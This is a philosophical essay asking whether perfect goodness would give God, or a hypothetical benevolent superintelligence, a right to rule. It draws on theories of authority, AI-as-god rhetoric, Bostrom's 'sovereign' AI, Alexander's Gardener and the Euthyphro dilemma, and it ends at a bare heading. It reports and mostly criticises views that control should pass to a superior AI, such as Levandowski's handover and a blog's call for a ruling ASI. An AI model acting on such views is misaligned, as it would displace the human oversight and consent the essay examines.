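# Divine Authority and Benevolent Superintelligence: Does Perfect Goodness Confer a Right to Rule?

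## What a right to rule is, and why God is the test case

Judaism, Christianity, Islam and other traditions hold that God has a right to command human beings, called divine authority. Philosophers of religion ask what could give God this right. Some writers on artificial intelligence have recently asked whether a benevolent machine far wiser than any human being would also have a right to tell people what to do.

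Little has been written so far on whether a benevolent superintelligence would have a right to rule. The literature on whether God has such a right is better developed, though younger than one might expect. The publisher of Murphy's *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2018), which first came out in 2002, bills it as the first book wholly on the topic. Most of the vocabulary comes from the literature on God's authority and from political philosophy, which usually discusses the authority of the state.

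### Two kinds of authority

People use the word "authority" for two different things. A doctor is an authority on what is wrong with her patient, and when she gives a diagnosis, the patient has a reason to believe it. Philosophers call this theoretical authority. Practical authority is the standing to give someone a duty by commanding them, so that the command itself is part of why they must act. Hadsell (2024), in *Divine authority as divine parenthood*, uses parents as the everyday case. When he tells his son to clean his room, the command gives the boy a reason to clean it, and normally a decisive one. By "decisive" he means that a person cannot fail to act on the reason without being unreasonable.

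God, as most believers conceive him, knows everything and is good, so if he commands an act, we can be sure that the act is right. On Hadsell's account, this doesn't prove that God has practical authority, because the act may have been right for reasons that have nothing to do with the command. Hadsell uses a test he takes from Murphy: a command is authoritative only if the fact that someone gave it explains, at least in part, why the act is right. A commandment against murder can have authority even though murder was already wrong, so long as the commandment is part of what explains why refraining from murder is right.

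Changing what people have reason to do doesn't give someone authority over them either. A bully who threatens to beat up a student gives him a good reason to hand over his lunch money, but nobody thinks the bully has authority over him. The student's reason is to avoid the beating, so if he could slip out the back door, he would do nothing wrong by keeping the money.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised October 2025), Thomas Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa discuss a harder case that David Enoch borrows from David Estlund. A dictator's child gives an order and means it as one, and the father's government will respond with violence if nobody carries it out. The child has tried to give people a reason to act and has succeeded, yet it still seems perverse to credit the child with authority. Enoch concludes that an order must produce its reason in the appropriate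 way. Christiano and Sciaraffa report the worry that nobody has drawn the line between appropriate and wayward cases very clearly. Hadsell's test at least gives the right verdict here, since the reason to obey comes entirely from the threat of violence and not from the order itself.

### The flood adviser

One example will help to keep several questions apart. Suppose that a town on a river has an adviser that never errs and wants only the town's good, and that everyone in the town knows this. One dry evening it tells a household to leave at once, because the river will flood during the night. The household would rather stay. Four questions arise:

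1. Should the household believe the adviser?
2. Should it comply, that is, leave?
3. Has the order itself created a duty to leave?
4. May the adviser use force if the household stays?

The household should believe the adviser's flood warning because it knows the adviser never errs. The case for complying is almost as simple. Floods drown people, the household presumably wants to live, and any parents there have a duty to get their children out.

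The household would have the same duty to its children if it had learned of the flood from an infallible gauge on the bridge instead of the adviser. It would also have the same reason to believe that the water is coming and the same reason to leave. A gauge can't command anyone, so the duty to the children doesn't show that the adviser's order is binding. The duty and the reasons come from the flood, which the adviser has only reported. To show that the adviser has practical authority, one would have to show that its order puts the household under a duty that the gauge's reading could not.

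That extra duty need not change what the household does, since the adviser orders only what there is good reason to do anyway, but it changes what is wrong with staying. A household that ignores the gauge is reckless, and may wrong its children. If the adviser has authority, a household that ignores the adviser is also disobedient, and the adviser may call it to account. On Hadsell's account, God's authority includes this power to hold people accountable for obeying. Swan, in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, a reply to Hadsell, treats this distinction as decisive. Someone who rejects God's directives may be foolish and self-deceived, and may have every reason to change course, even if God lacks the standing to obligate her "simply by commanding".

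Political philosophers have another mark of authority, though it works less well on this adviser. Most of them hold that a legitimate authority's directives are content-independent reasons, meaning that the duty comes from who issued the directive and not from what it says. Robert Paul Wolff, an anarchist about the state, described obedience as doing what someone tells you to do "because he tells you to do it". This is a point about what makes the act a duty. As Christiano and Sciaraffa note, a state is satisfied if people conform, whatever their motives. For example, a driver on an empty road might be safe at 60 miles per hour where the speed limit is 55, but if the legislature has authority, he still has a duty to keep to 55.

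An adviser that never errs can look like a real authority. If it told a household to paint the front door green, the household would have good reason to do so, whatever it thought of green, because the adviser must know something. That reason would hold for any order, just as it does with a real authority, but it would be the kind of reason a gauge gives, which is evidence that painting the door is a good idea. With fallible rulers, authority and good advice rarely look alike for long, since sooner or later the ruler gives a bad order. An infallible ruler never does, so the only way to tell authority from good advice is to ask what explains the duty to obey.

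### Force, and what "right to rule" adds

Suppose the household stays and the adviser can send people to carry them out of the house. Whether the adviser may do so is separate from whether the household has a duty to obey. A neighbour who drags a sleeping man from a burning house acts well, though the sleeper had no duty to obey him. Conversely, someone who has promised to help a friend move house has a duty to turn up, but the friend may not force him to come.

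Christiano and Sciaraffa distinguish three statuses a government might have. It might have only the liberty to rule, meaning that it may issue and enforce directives whether or not anyone has a duty to obey. It might have a normative power to impose duties. A normative power is an ability to change what people owe or may do by following a recognised procedure. A person uses one on herself when she makes a promise, and a legislature with authority uses one on drivers when it enacts a speed limit. A government with the right to rule has the liberty, the power, and a claim to its subjects' obedience, so they owe that obedience to it.

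Here, a right to rule means practical authority over a whole population, with permission to enforce it. This is close to common usage. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, authority means a right to issue commands and possibly to enforce them by coercion, though philosophers dispute whether legitimate authority always brings a duty to obey. Joseph Raz, probably the most influential recent theorist of authority, begins, as Kirby points out, from the "common thought" that authority is the right to rule. Elsewhere he insists that someone can have the power to impose duties without any matching right that people violate when they disobey. The disagreement is partly about words, and the four questions help avoid getting stuck in it, because anyone who says that the adviser "has authority" can say which question they are answering.

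Obedience does not settle whether the adviser has a right to rule. If the whole town does whatever the adviser says because people believe they must, the adviser has what political philosophers call de facto authority, but their belief may be mistaken.

### Why God

Most complaints against governments are about error, ignorance or corruption. These faults obscure the more basic question of whether anyone has a right to rule. When someone who doubts the right of a king or parliament can point to a famine or a bribe, it is hard to tell whether the doubt concerns this ruler or ruling in general.

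Perfect-being theologians work out what God is like by asking what an absolutely perfect being would have to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness*, such a being is omniscient, omnipotent and perfectly good, which means it has the best possible desires and character and acts in an unsurpassably excellent way. An omniscient being makes no mistakes and knows everyone's circumstances, and a being with the best possible desires doesn't take bribes. All three complaints therefore fail by definition, and any objection that survives must be to rule itself, that is, to one party having the standing to settle what another must do, however well it settles it.

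The test doesn't require that God exist, because the question is whether people would have a duty to obey such a being if there were one. Murphy reports that theists and nontheists alike mostly say yes, but he disagrees. He accepts the compliance thesis, that people always have decisive reason to do what God commands, and rejects the stronger authority thesis, that God's commanding an act is what makes it a duty for every created rational being. Pruss (2007) defines divine authority as the doctrine that all people morally owe God obedience, and agrees with Murphy that the standard justifications don't establish such a duty for everyone.

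The test depends on not counting authority as a perfection. If it were one, a perfect being would have the right to command by definition. Hadsell, following Murphy, thinks there are good grounds for excluding it, and the argument over that belongs with the argument over goodness.

The question also matters for theology because divine command theory, the view that God's commands explain moral obligations, needs God to have authority before he issues any commands. Otherwise the commands would explain nothing. Hadsell quotes one of the theory's defenders, C. Stephen Evans, who recognizes the difficulty and asks why a human being should obey God's commands at all. Philosophical anarchists deny that any state has the right to rule, and Hadsell observes that objections to the state's claim will often apply to God's as well, since both claim authority over others. Objections that depend on the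 state being badly run do not apply to God, but his perfection does not answer the anarchist objection that nobody can acquire authority over an adult without her consent.

Philosophers and theologians have proposed many grounds for God's authority, and five of them cover most of the ground:

- Goodness: a perfect being would command only what is good, so nobody could have a sound reason to refuse it.
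- Knowledge: God knows what is good for each person better than that person does, so his judgement should replace hers.
- Creation: God made everyone, and a maker has rights over what he makes, as an owner does or, on Hadsell's own theory, as a parent does.
- Power: God can reward and punish without limit, and nobody can resist him.
- Acceptance: God has authority over those who have agreed to his rule, as the Israelites do at Sinai in the book of Exodus, which is roughly Swan's position.

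A defender might combine several of these, but must still explain, for each one, how an order adds a duty beyond any we would already have because the order is sensible.

### Benevolent superintelligence

The AI in the comparison is a benevolent superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in judgement and power and reliably aims at what is good for people. A superintelligence need not be benevolent: Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defined superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", which doesn't include benevolence. Benevolence is an extra assumption made for the sake of argument, just as theologians assume God's perfection.

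As of late 2026, superintelligence "remains hypothetical", as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* puts it, and researchers have no agreed technical threshold for deciding when it has arrived. The word is also used loosely. Donald Trump now uses "super intelligence" as a substitute for "artificial intelligence", and Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* criticizes executives for doing much the same. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", he meant a self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. His forecast was a worried one, and in the same post he argued against any "handover" of society to AI.

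Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that governance theorists have always assumed that rulers and their subjects have comparable minds, and that much of their theory depends on this assumption. That seems about right for theories of the state. But philosophers of divine authority have only ever discussed a ruler whose mind is infinitely greater than its subjects', which is the main reason to begin with them.

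A superintelligence would still fall short of God on any account. It could have far better judgement than ours without being omniscient, and even if it reliably aimed at our good, it might occasionally fail to do so. The flood adviser never errs, so it is a generous stand-in for a superintelligence. If the adviser's knowledge and goodwill give it no right to rule, then a machine with somewhat less of both gets no such right from them either. But if they do give the adviser that right, a superintelligence might still lack it, because the argument for the adviser's right might depend on its never being wrong.

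## AI described as a god, and what speakers mean by it

Many people already describe AI as a god, or as something that will soon become one, but they mean different things by it. Some are describing how powerful AI could become. Others hope that it will do for people what religions say God will do, and critics of that hope, including the Vatican, call it idolatry. The word also comes up in work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), when writers ask how a superintelligence ought to treat us. This last discussion is the only one in which people regularly ask whether a machine should govern, and even there few claim that anyone would have a duty to obey it.

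### God-like power

In April 2023 the *Financial Times* published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. Hogarth (2023) complained that the abbreviation AGI, for "artificial general intelligence", failed to capture the enormity of what it described. AGI usually refers to a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and do any task a human can. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it.

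This definition doesn't require the machine to be good or even wise. Hogarth feared the machine might make the human race obsolete or destroy it, so his comparison fits Zeus better than the God of perfect-being theology. He asked for more human control. He was angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting all life on Earth without democratic oversight, and he thought many people in the industry would welcome governments stepping in.

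Hogarth also quotes Ke Jie, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's program in 2017 and said it had become "like a god of Go". Ke was talking about how well it played. A player who ignores such a program's advice will probably lose, but he doesn't wrong the program.

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, argued about Hogarth's phrase. One called it sensationalist and an easy target for critics. Another replied that "god-like" refers to the properties people have traditionally associated with gods, not to an actual God. That is a fair account of what Hogarth meant, but people have traditionally associated gods with justice and a claim to obedience as well as with power, so the phrase can suggest more than he intended.

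Elon Musk used similar language the same month, in an interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson. Futurism quotes him as saying that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had wanted "basically a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible". Musk was objecting to that goal. He also said that Page had called him a speciesist, meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species, and, according to Business Insider, that the two had not spoken in years. This is only Musk's account of the conversation.

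The charge of speciesism, if Page made it, is that it would be wrong to care about humans and ignore the interests of machines. That is a claim about moral status, and even if it is right, it wouldn't give a machine any authority. The interests of a horse or a small child count, but neither can give an adult a duty by issuing an order.

In November 2023 Musk used the phrase again, this time as a joke, when the *New York Times* journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him about the copyright lawsuits over AI training. Musk replied that by the time the courts decided them there would be a digital god, and people could ask it. A god that people consult for answers would be a theoretical authority. To settle a lawsuit it would also need jurisdiction, which a court gets from a legal system regardless of how much its judges know.

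### Hopes for a machine god

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, made the best-known attempt to found a religion around AI. He set up a church called Way of the Future, whose stated purpose, *Wired* reported in 2017, was to develop and promote a "Godhead" based on AI. Levandowski told the magazine that he didn't expect a god that throws lightning, but that he saw no better word for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He closed the church at the end of 2020 and said in 2023 that he was reviving it.

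Levandowski argued that humans run the planet because they are smarter than other animals, so when something much smarter arrives, control will pass to it. He wanted the handover to be peaceful and the new power to know who had helped it. He hoped it would look after people as respected elders and leave them some rights.

Levandowski is making a forecast about power and advising people on how to get on with whoever holds it. Humans control other animals by being cleverer than they are, but a sheep that escapes its field has not broken a duty to the farmer. Levandowski's reason for helping the machine is close to a bullied student's reason for handing over his lunch money, which is to avoid being hurt by someone stronger.

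Similar hopes surfaced in the press in May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, about AI. For the *New York Times* report *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo's warnings are dismissed*, Metz (2026) visited A.G.I. House, a San Francisco mansion that hosts meetings and programming events. In a remark highlighted by the newsletter Creative Good, Metz writes that people in the city now say without irony that they want to build "a machine God". One of the house's founders told him that AI and its capabilities "represent something analogous to the Second Coming".

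Gregory Kaebnick, director of research at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, discusses the same founder in the center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* According to Kaebnick, the founder thinks AI "displaces God" because it will achieve the outcomes that many religions say their deities can achieve.

If the founder is right and AI cures every disease and ends poverty, people will have a great deal to thank it for. But a drug company that cured every disease would not gain the right to tell its patients where to live. An argument from benefits to authority needs a further premise, such as that gratitude requires obedience, and the founder's reported remarks don't include one.

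Kaebnick asks whether the founder's view is a way of dismissing regulation, since it sounds absurd to regulate God. He imagines two replies that A.G.I. House might make to the pope. The first is that AI is coming and nobody can stop it, which is a claim about power. Kaebnick points out that someone could accept it and conclude that we should flee. The second is that AI will be wonderful, so we should celebrate it. This reply requires an independent reason to think that what AI chooses will be good, a point Kaebnick makes by applying Plato's Euthyphro dilemma to AI.

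Any argument that a machine should rule would have to start from the second reply. On that reply, the machine's rule would be good for us, but this doesn't explain why we would owe the machine obedience.

### The charge of idolatry

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two of its departments issued on 28 January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, observes that some people are turning to AI for meaning or fulfilment. Catholic teaching holds that only communion with God can satisfy these longings. The note calls the attempt to replace God with something humans have made idolatry, and cites the Israelites' worship of the golden calf in Exodus. It adds that AI may be more seductive than older idols, because the idols mocked in the Psalms have mouths but do not speak, whereas AI can speak, or at least gives the illusion of speaking.

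The Vatican also argues that AI is a "pale reflection of humanity", because people design it, train it on human-made material and keep it running with their labour. It concludes that those who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work".

Pope Leo returned to the subject in his encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*. According to Kaebnick, the pope holds that AI is neither inherently evil nor morally neutral, and that seeing it as replacing God is a form of idolatry. He also wants regulation and more open intellectual property rules to keep power over AI from ending up with a tiny group of very rich people.

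The Franciscan priest Paolo Benanti, one of the encyclical's advisers, explicitly linked religion and power in the *Wall Street Journal*. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pope's encyclical injects religion into AI debate* (2026), he wrote that a "new priesthood" had emerged in Silicon Valley, whose members speak of extinction and salvation. He aimed this at both the people racing to build AGI before the wrong people do and those trying to hold it back until the right safeguards exist.

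The charge of idolatry does little by itself to settle whether a superintelligence has a right to rule. Catholics think they owe obedience to parents, bishops and magistrates, but they may not worship any of them. So a Catholic could agree that a superintelligence is not a god and still ask whether it might have the kind of authority a magistrate has.

Two other claims in the note bear on that question more directly. The first is that only a human person can be morally responsible, from which the Vatican concludes that it is unworthy of us to transfer responsibility to a machine. If that is true, an AI could not answer for its orders. It is also hard to see how it could call anyone else to account for disobeying, which on Hadsell's view is part of what authority involves. But the premise is contested. The second claim is that even an AGI that seemed truly intelligent would remain merely functional,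 performing tasks without a mind in the full sense. Someone who thinks a future machine could have a mind would reject this, and might then accept that the machine could be responsible.

The other is that AI is "an extension of human power". This is persuasive about current systems, since a company decides what its chatbot will and won't say, and anyone who took orders from the chatbot would largely be taking orders from the company. The claim is weaker for a superintelligence whose judgement far exceeds its makers'. Such a system might still have been built to serve their interests, but a benevolent one is assumed to aim reliably at the good of everybody, including people its makers dislike.

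### The god as a design problem

In work on alignment, a god is something people might build, so its character is partly up to them. Interfluidity's April 2023 blog post *Alignment is the problem of God's love* argues that sufficiently advanced AIs with wills of their own would be indistinguishable from gods, so aligning them means bringing about "a just and loving god or gods". But people have disagreed for centuries about how such a god would behave.

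The blogger lists some of the disputes. Should the god let us do things it thinks will harm us, or guide us like a parent, by command if necessary? Should it trade some lives against others by its own calculation, or give us a say? How much should animals count, or a fetus, or the trillions of humans an AI could simulate? The blogger concludes that research cannot solve the alignment problem, and that people who believe such AIs are coming should probably oppose the technology outright.

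People who disagree about abortion still agree that a machine should not kill everyone, and a design could aim at what they agree on. But "benevolent superintelligence" can refer to several different kinds of system. One that only gave advice would need no standing to command, and one that stepped in only to prevent catastrophes would need permission to use force in those cases. An AI that commanded people for their own good would need practical authority over them. Whether the question of a right to rule arises therefore depends partly on what its makers choose to build.

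The blogger also considers an AI that hides its influence, or even its existence, to spare our pride, and leaves us only an illusion of free will. Such an AI might control everything without having any authority, because a command has to reach the people it is meant to bind. Thomas Aquinas made a similar point in the thirteenth century, writing that a law has no binding force until the lawgiver makes it known.

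#### Bostrom's sovereign

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplies the best-known terms for these choices. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-range goals. The flood adviser would be an oracle if it only answered the town's questions about the river, and a genie if it built a flood wall on the town's orders and then stopped. It would be a sovereign if it had a standing instruction to keep the town safe and did whatever that required without being asked.

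A political sovereign has supreme authority, but Bostrom defines a sovereign AI by how it operates. It need not give anyone orders. It might, for example, protect a town from flooding by moving a river. Its mandate comes from the people who built it, who may be a few engineers in another country, and his definition leaves open whether the people affected have consented.

Bostrom also thinks the three types differ less than their names suggest. A genie that did what people meant, not just what they said, would need much of the same understanding of human wishes as a sovereign. An oracle could give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

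#### The Gardener

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, comes closer to an argument for rule in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about why competition so often produces results that nobody wants. He takes the name Moloch from the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In one of the essay's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly earnings by $1, so without filters no farm earns anything. If every farm pays $300 a month for a filter that removes its waste, each earns $700.

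Then one owner switches his filter off. He earns $999, because he saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, while the others drop to $699. Every other owner faces the same choice and earns more by switching off, whatever the rest do. If *k* farms have switched off, a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*. Once 400 have switched off, even the polluters earn only $600, less than the $700 they earned when everyone was filtering, but each remaining owner would still earn more by switching off.

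An inspector who could force every owner on the lake to run a filter would make them all better off. Alexander thinks that much of history follows the same pattern, and that governments don't solve the problem because they compete with one another too. He hopes humanity will install a superintelligence over the whole universe, which he calls a Gardener, to protect human values from being destroyed by competition.

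This argument gives the owners a reason to want someone with power over them, even if that ruler knows no better than they do. All thousand may understand the problem perfectly and still be unable to solve it. The argument therefore supports permission to enforce, which was the fourth question about the flood adviser. But an ordinary lake authority with a few inspectors would also solve the problem, so at this scale the argument supports government in general. Alexander brings in superintelligence only because he thinks nothing weaker could police everyone at once.

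The argument also doesn't explain why we would owe an AI obedience just because we would all be better off if it ruled. The same gap appears in Christian Transhumanism's *The ASI Leviathan*, one of the few texts that say outright that an AI should rule. It says that artificial superintelligence "must rule to shepherd human flourishing". The title comes from *Leviathan* (1651), in which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a sovereign to save them from war with one another. The blog proposes a machine that would punish aggression swiftly and interfere in people's lives only to prevent harm. It cites Paul's letter to the Romans, which says that governing authorities exist to restrain evil. It also says that the machine must be a steward and never a "false god".

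Hobbes called the state a "mortal god", but he thought its right to rule came from a covenant people make with one another to accept a sovereign, and that its usefulness alone was not enough. Christian Transhumanism shares his fear of disorder but leaves out the covenant. It also calls for every part of the system to remain open to criticism and correction, whereas Hobbes denied that subjects may hold their sovereign to account. A machine that people could correct in every respect would be closer to a civil servant than to Hobbes's sovereign.

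#### Living under a god-like mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment and the founder of LessWrong, has long had doubts about living with such a being even if it were kind. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he criticises C. S. Lewis's Narnia books because Aslan, the lion who stands for Christ, does the important work and reduces the children to hangers-on. He has the same complaint about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines called Minds run a society without poverty and do the important work while humans live pleasant lives. Yudkowsky thinks the people of the Culture have lost something, even though none of them is badly governed.

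In a later post, *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky suggests that it may be better to give the world improved rules that people can understand and plan around than to add a deity they can pray to. In 2004 he had proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish to be. One of his stated aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny.

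An AI that worked only by changing the background rules would give no commands, so it would not need practical authority. People could not disobey its rules, just as they cannot disobey gravity. They might still object that someone else had the power to set those rules. That complaint is about domination, and it applies whether or not anyone receives an order.

### What people do when God and AI come together

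A few studies have looked at whether people who are not AI researchers connect AI with God. Nicolas Spatola and Karolina Urbanska (2020) ran two experiments in *God-like robots*. In the first, participants rated their positive and negative attitudes towards AI, robots, divine beings, humans and animals. When the researchers sorted the ratings by similarity, AI and robots were grouped with divine beings, and humans with animals. In the second, they flashed a word too briefly for participants to notice, then asked them to say as quickly as they could whether a string of letters was a real word. Participants recognised religious words faster than neutral ones after a hidden word about AI or robots, just as they did after a hidden word about God.

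These results show an association, and people may rate God and robots alike because both are powerful and unfamiliar, without believing that robots are divine. The second experiment also depends on hidden cues, and psychologists have had trouble repeating some prominent findings about religious cues. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan reported that people who had unscrambled sentences containing religious words gave more money to a stranger. Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough (2015) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and did not find the effect.

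*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, by Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright (2023), addresses a question close to authority, which is whether people will take an AI's advice. In eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants in total, they prompted some people to think about God and then offered recommendations from an AI or a human on choices ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. People who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider the AI's recommendation and relied less on the human's. In data on 53,563 people in 21 countries, religion was also associated with greater use of robo-advisers, programs that give automated investment advice. This finding is correlational, so other differences between people who use robo-advisers and people who don't could explain it.

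Karataş and Cutright attribute the result to lower trust in human advisers rather than to believers seeing AI as something like God. In their account, thinking about God made people feel small and reminded them that humans make mistakes, which lowered that trust. They also tested whether people were responding to AI because it seemed as mysterious as God, and found no support for that. Participants were deciding whose advice to take and none received an order, so the experiments bear on whether people will treat AI as an expert.

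Machines did worse in an actual religious setting. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023) studied visitors to a Buddhist temple that had introduced a robot preacher. They then randomly assigned worshippers at a Taoist temple to hear a sermon from either a robot or a human. Worshippers found the robot less credible, and those who heard it showed less religious commitment afterwards. A further online experiment suggested that this was partly because people didn't think the robot had a mind. If so, people may be impressed by a machine's abilities and still not accept it in a role that carries moral authority.

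In *"Blessed by the algorithm"* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler examined unprompted Twitter posts by people who used that phrase when a platform had benefited them, for example by showing their videos to a large audience or offering them a good job. She reads the posts as a sign that people think about AI in implicitly religious ways, even in supposedly secular societies.

Many of these posts are jokes, and people who feel blessed by an algorithm need not think they owe it anything. But a delivery driver whose app decides which jobs he gets may well do what the app rewards, whatever he thinks of it. The platform has power over his working day, and he goes along with it because he needs the money.

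## The Euthyphro dilemma asked of God and of an AI

Anyone who hopes a machine will choose well for us needs some idea of what would make its choices good. Plato raised the same question about the Greek gods in *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro meet outside an Athenian magistrate's office, Socrates because he is charged with impiety and Euthyphro because he is prosecuting his own father. One of Euthyphro's workmen got drunk and killed a household slave. The father tied the workman up, threw him into a ditch and sent a messenger to Athens to ask a religious adviser what to do. The workman died of hunger and cold before the messenger came back. Euthyphro is sure that prosecuting his father is holy, so Socrates asks him what holiness is.

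Euthyphro answers that the holy is what is dear to the gods. But the gods in Greek stories quarrel, and Socrates says they must quarrel mostly about right and wrong. An act that pleases Zeus may be hateful to Cronus, which would make it both holy and unholy. The two men amend the definition so that the holy is what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

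### Plato's argument

Euthyphro doesn't understand the question, so Socrates takes him through it in steps (10a to 11b in the standard page numbering):

1. A thing counts as carried because someone carries it. Nobody carries it because it is already a carried thing. The same holds for leading and seeing.
2. The same holds for loving. A thing is dear to the gods because they love it, and they don't love it because it is dear to them.
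3. The gods love the holy because it is holy.
4. Suppose that being holy and being dear to the gods were the same thing. Then, by step 3, the gods would love what is dear to them because it is dear to them, which contradicts step 2. And by step 2, the holy would be holy because the gods love it, which contradicts step 3.
5. So being holy and being dear to the gods are different things.

In the summary printed with Project Gutenberg's *Euthyphro*, the translator Benjamin Jowett states the principle behind the first two steps as "the act precedes the state". Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has said only that the gods love holiness, not what holiness is. The definition would fail even if the gods loved every holy thing and nothing else. Similarly, every mathematician might admire a proof, but their admiration doesn't make it valid.

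The argument depends most on step 3, which Euthyphro accepts without giving a reason. He could have said instead that nothing is holy until the gods love it. Plato shows that Euthyphro can't keep his definition and also say that the gods love holy things because they are holy, but he doesn't show which of the two Euthyphro should give up.

### One God instead of many

If there is only one God, the problem of quarrelling gods disappears. Philosophers also usually replace holiness and love with rightness and command, asking whether God commands acts because they are right or whether acts are right because he commands them.

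Koons (2012), in *Can God's Goodness Save the Divine Command Theory from Euthyphro?*, argues that if God's commands make acts right, murder is wrong only because God forbids it, not because it harms the victim. People would also have a duty to torture an innocent child to death if God commanded it. Morriston (2001), in *Must There Be a Standard of Moral Goodness Apart from God?*, argues that if God has no moral reason to command one thing rather than another, his commands are morally arbitrary and we have no obligation to obey them.

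Some believers accept these consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* lists "bite the bullet" first among the standard responses. A believer who responds this way can point out that God has forbidden torture, so nobody needs to worry about being told to do it. But she cannot say that God forbade it because it is cruel.

If acts are right or wrong regardless of what God commands, he can have excellent reasons for his commands, but he does not make morality. He knows it perfectly and tells us about it. His forbidding murder, for example, would not be what makes it wrong. Many theists dislike this view because God would then have to obey the moral law just as we do.

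An independent standard of goodness wouldn't rule out practical authority. A parliament doesn't invent morality, but it can give drivers a duty to keep to the left. God might similarly give people a duty to rest on one day of the week and not another, if he had authority over them. The independent standard leaves open whether he does. It only means that he doesn't get that authority by being the source of right and wrong.

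### God's nature as the standard

Many recent defenders of divine command theory try to avoid both results by separating goodness from obligation. On their view, God's commands create our obligations, but he is loving and just by nature, so he would never command cruelty. Robert Adams (1979), in *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again*, suggested that theists should identify wrongness with being contrary to the commands of a loving God, so disobeying a cruel god would not in itself be wrong.

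This seems to bring an independent standard back in, because we can ask what makes a loving nature good. William Alston, who didn't hold the theory himself, suggested that its supporters could reply that God himself is the standard. He compared "triangle" with "a metre long". Something is a triangle if it fits a general description, such as being a closed, flat figure with three straight sides. But suppose that a table is a metre long if it is as long as a certain metal bar in Paris. The table is then a metre long because it matches one particular object, rather than a general description.

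Alston thought that "good" works like "a metre long", with God as the standard. Love is good because God is loving, and a person is good to the extent that she resembles God in moral character. A wicked king resembles God in being a ruler, but that kind of resemblance doesn't make him good. In his later work, Adams also defined excellence as resembling God. Koons quotes him accepting that if there were no God, nothing would be excellent in our sense of the word, though people in such a world might use a similar word for some other property.

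Critics reply that this only moves Plato's question. Is God good because he is loving, or is love good because God is loving? On the first answer, love would be good even if God did not exist, so the standard of goodness is again independent of God. To avoid this, Alston has to say that love is good because it is one of God's features. Morriston asks why love's goodness should depend on who has it.

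Alston answers that explanations have to stop somewhere. If someone asks why a table is a metre long, we can say that it matches the standard metre bar, and the explanation ends there. A philosopher who thinks love is good in itself will also eventually run out of reasons. So Alston thinks stopping at God is no more arbitrary than stopping at a general principle. This is a fair reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that God is the better place to stop. Morriston would stop at love and justice themselves, since adding God complicates the theory without explaining anything more.

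The comparison with the metre bar also fails in one respect, as Alston admits. People could have chosen a different bar, but he doesn't think it is arbitrary that God is the standard. The obvious reason for choosing God is that nobody else is perfectly loving and just, but anyone who gives this reason is already treating love and justice as what matters. Morriston, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, also thinks that the bar only settled which length the word "metre" refers to. If the bar had shrunk one night, a table that was a metre long would still have been a metre long in the morning. In the same way, believers might learn what "good" means by thinking about God, even if God isn't what makes good things good.

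Kowalski (2010), in *Remembering Alston's 'evaluative particularism'*, raises a more practical problem. Anyone can measure a stick by holding it against a metal bar, but before we can use God as a standard we have to find out what he is like. Kowalski argues that scripture doesn't give us data comparable to those of science.

Koons thinks the comparison with the metre bar leaves God's goodness without any content. If a length counts as a metre because the bar has it, he argues, we can't also say the bar is a metre long because it has that length. So if love counts as good because God has it, we can't also say God is good because he is loving, and the same goes for justice and any other feature. Alston holds both that God is good because he is loving and that love is good because God has it.

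Alston can perhaps say both that God is good because he is loving and that love is good because God is loving. Similarly, the standard metre bar is a metre long because of its length, and that length counts as a metre because it is the bar's. The two claims answer different questions, so they aren't circular. But this doesn't answer Morriston, who asks why love should need God to count as good.

Alston's view also implies that if God were not loving and just, nobody could be morally good or bad, which Morriston finds implausible. Defenders can reply that God couldn't fail to be loving, and that on the standard logical account any "if" statement about an impossible situation is true. But on that account it is also true that if God were not loving, people could still be good, which Alston has to deny.

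Some theists answer the dilemma with the doctrine of divine simplicity, which says that God has no parts or separate qualities and is identical with his own nature. If God is identical with his goodness, Plato's question about how the two are related doesn't arise. Morriston grants that this works for those who accept the doctrine, but he can't see how a person could be identical with a nature.

### Mill against Mansel

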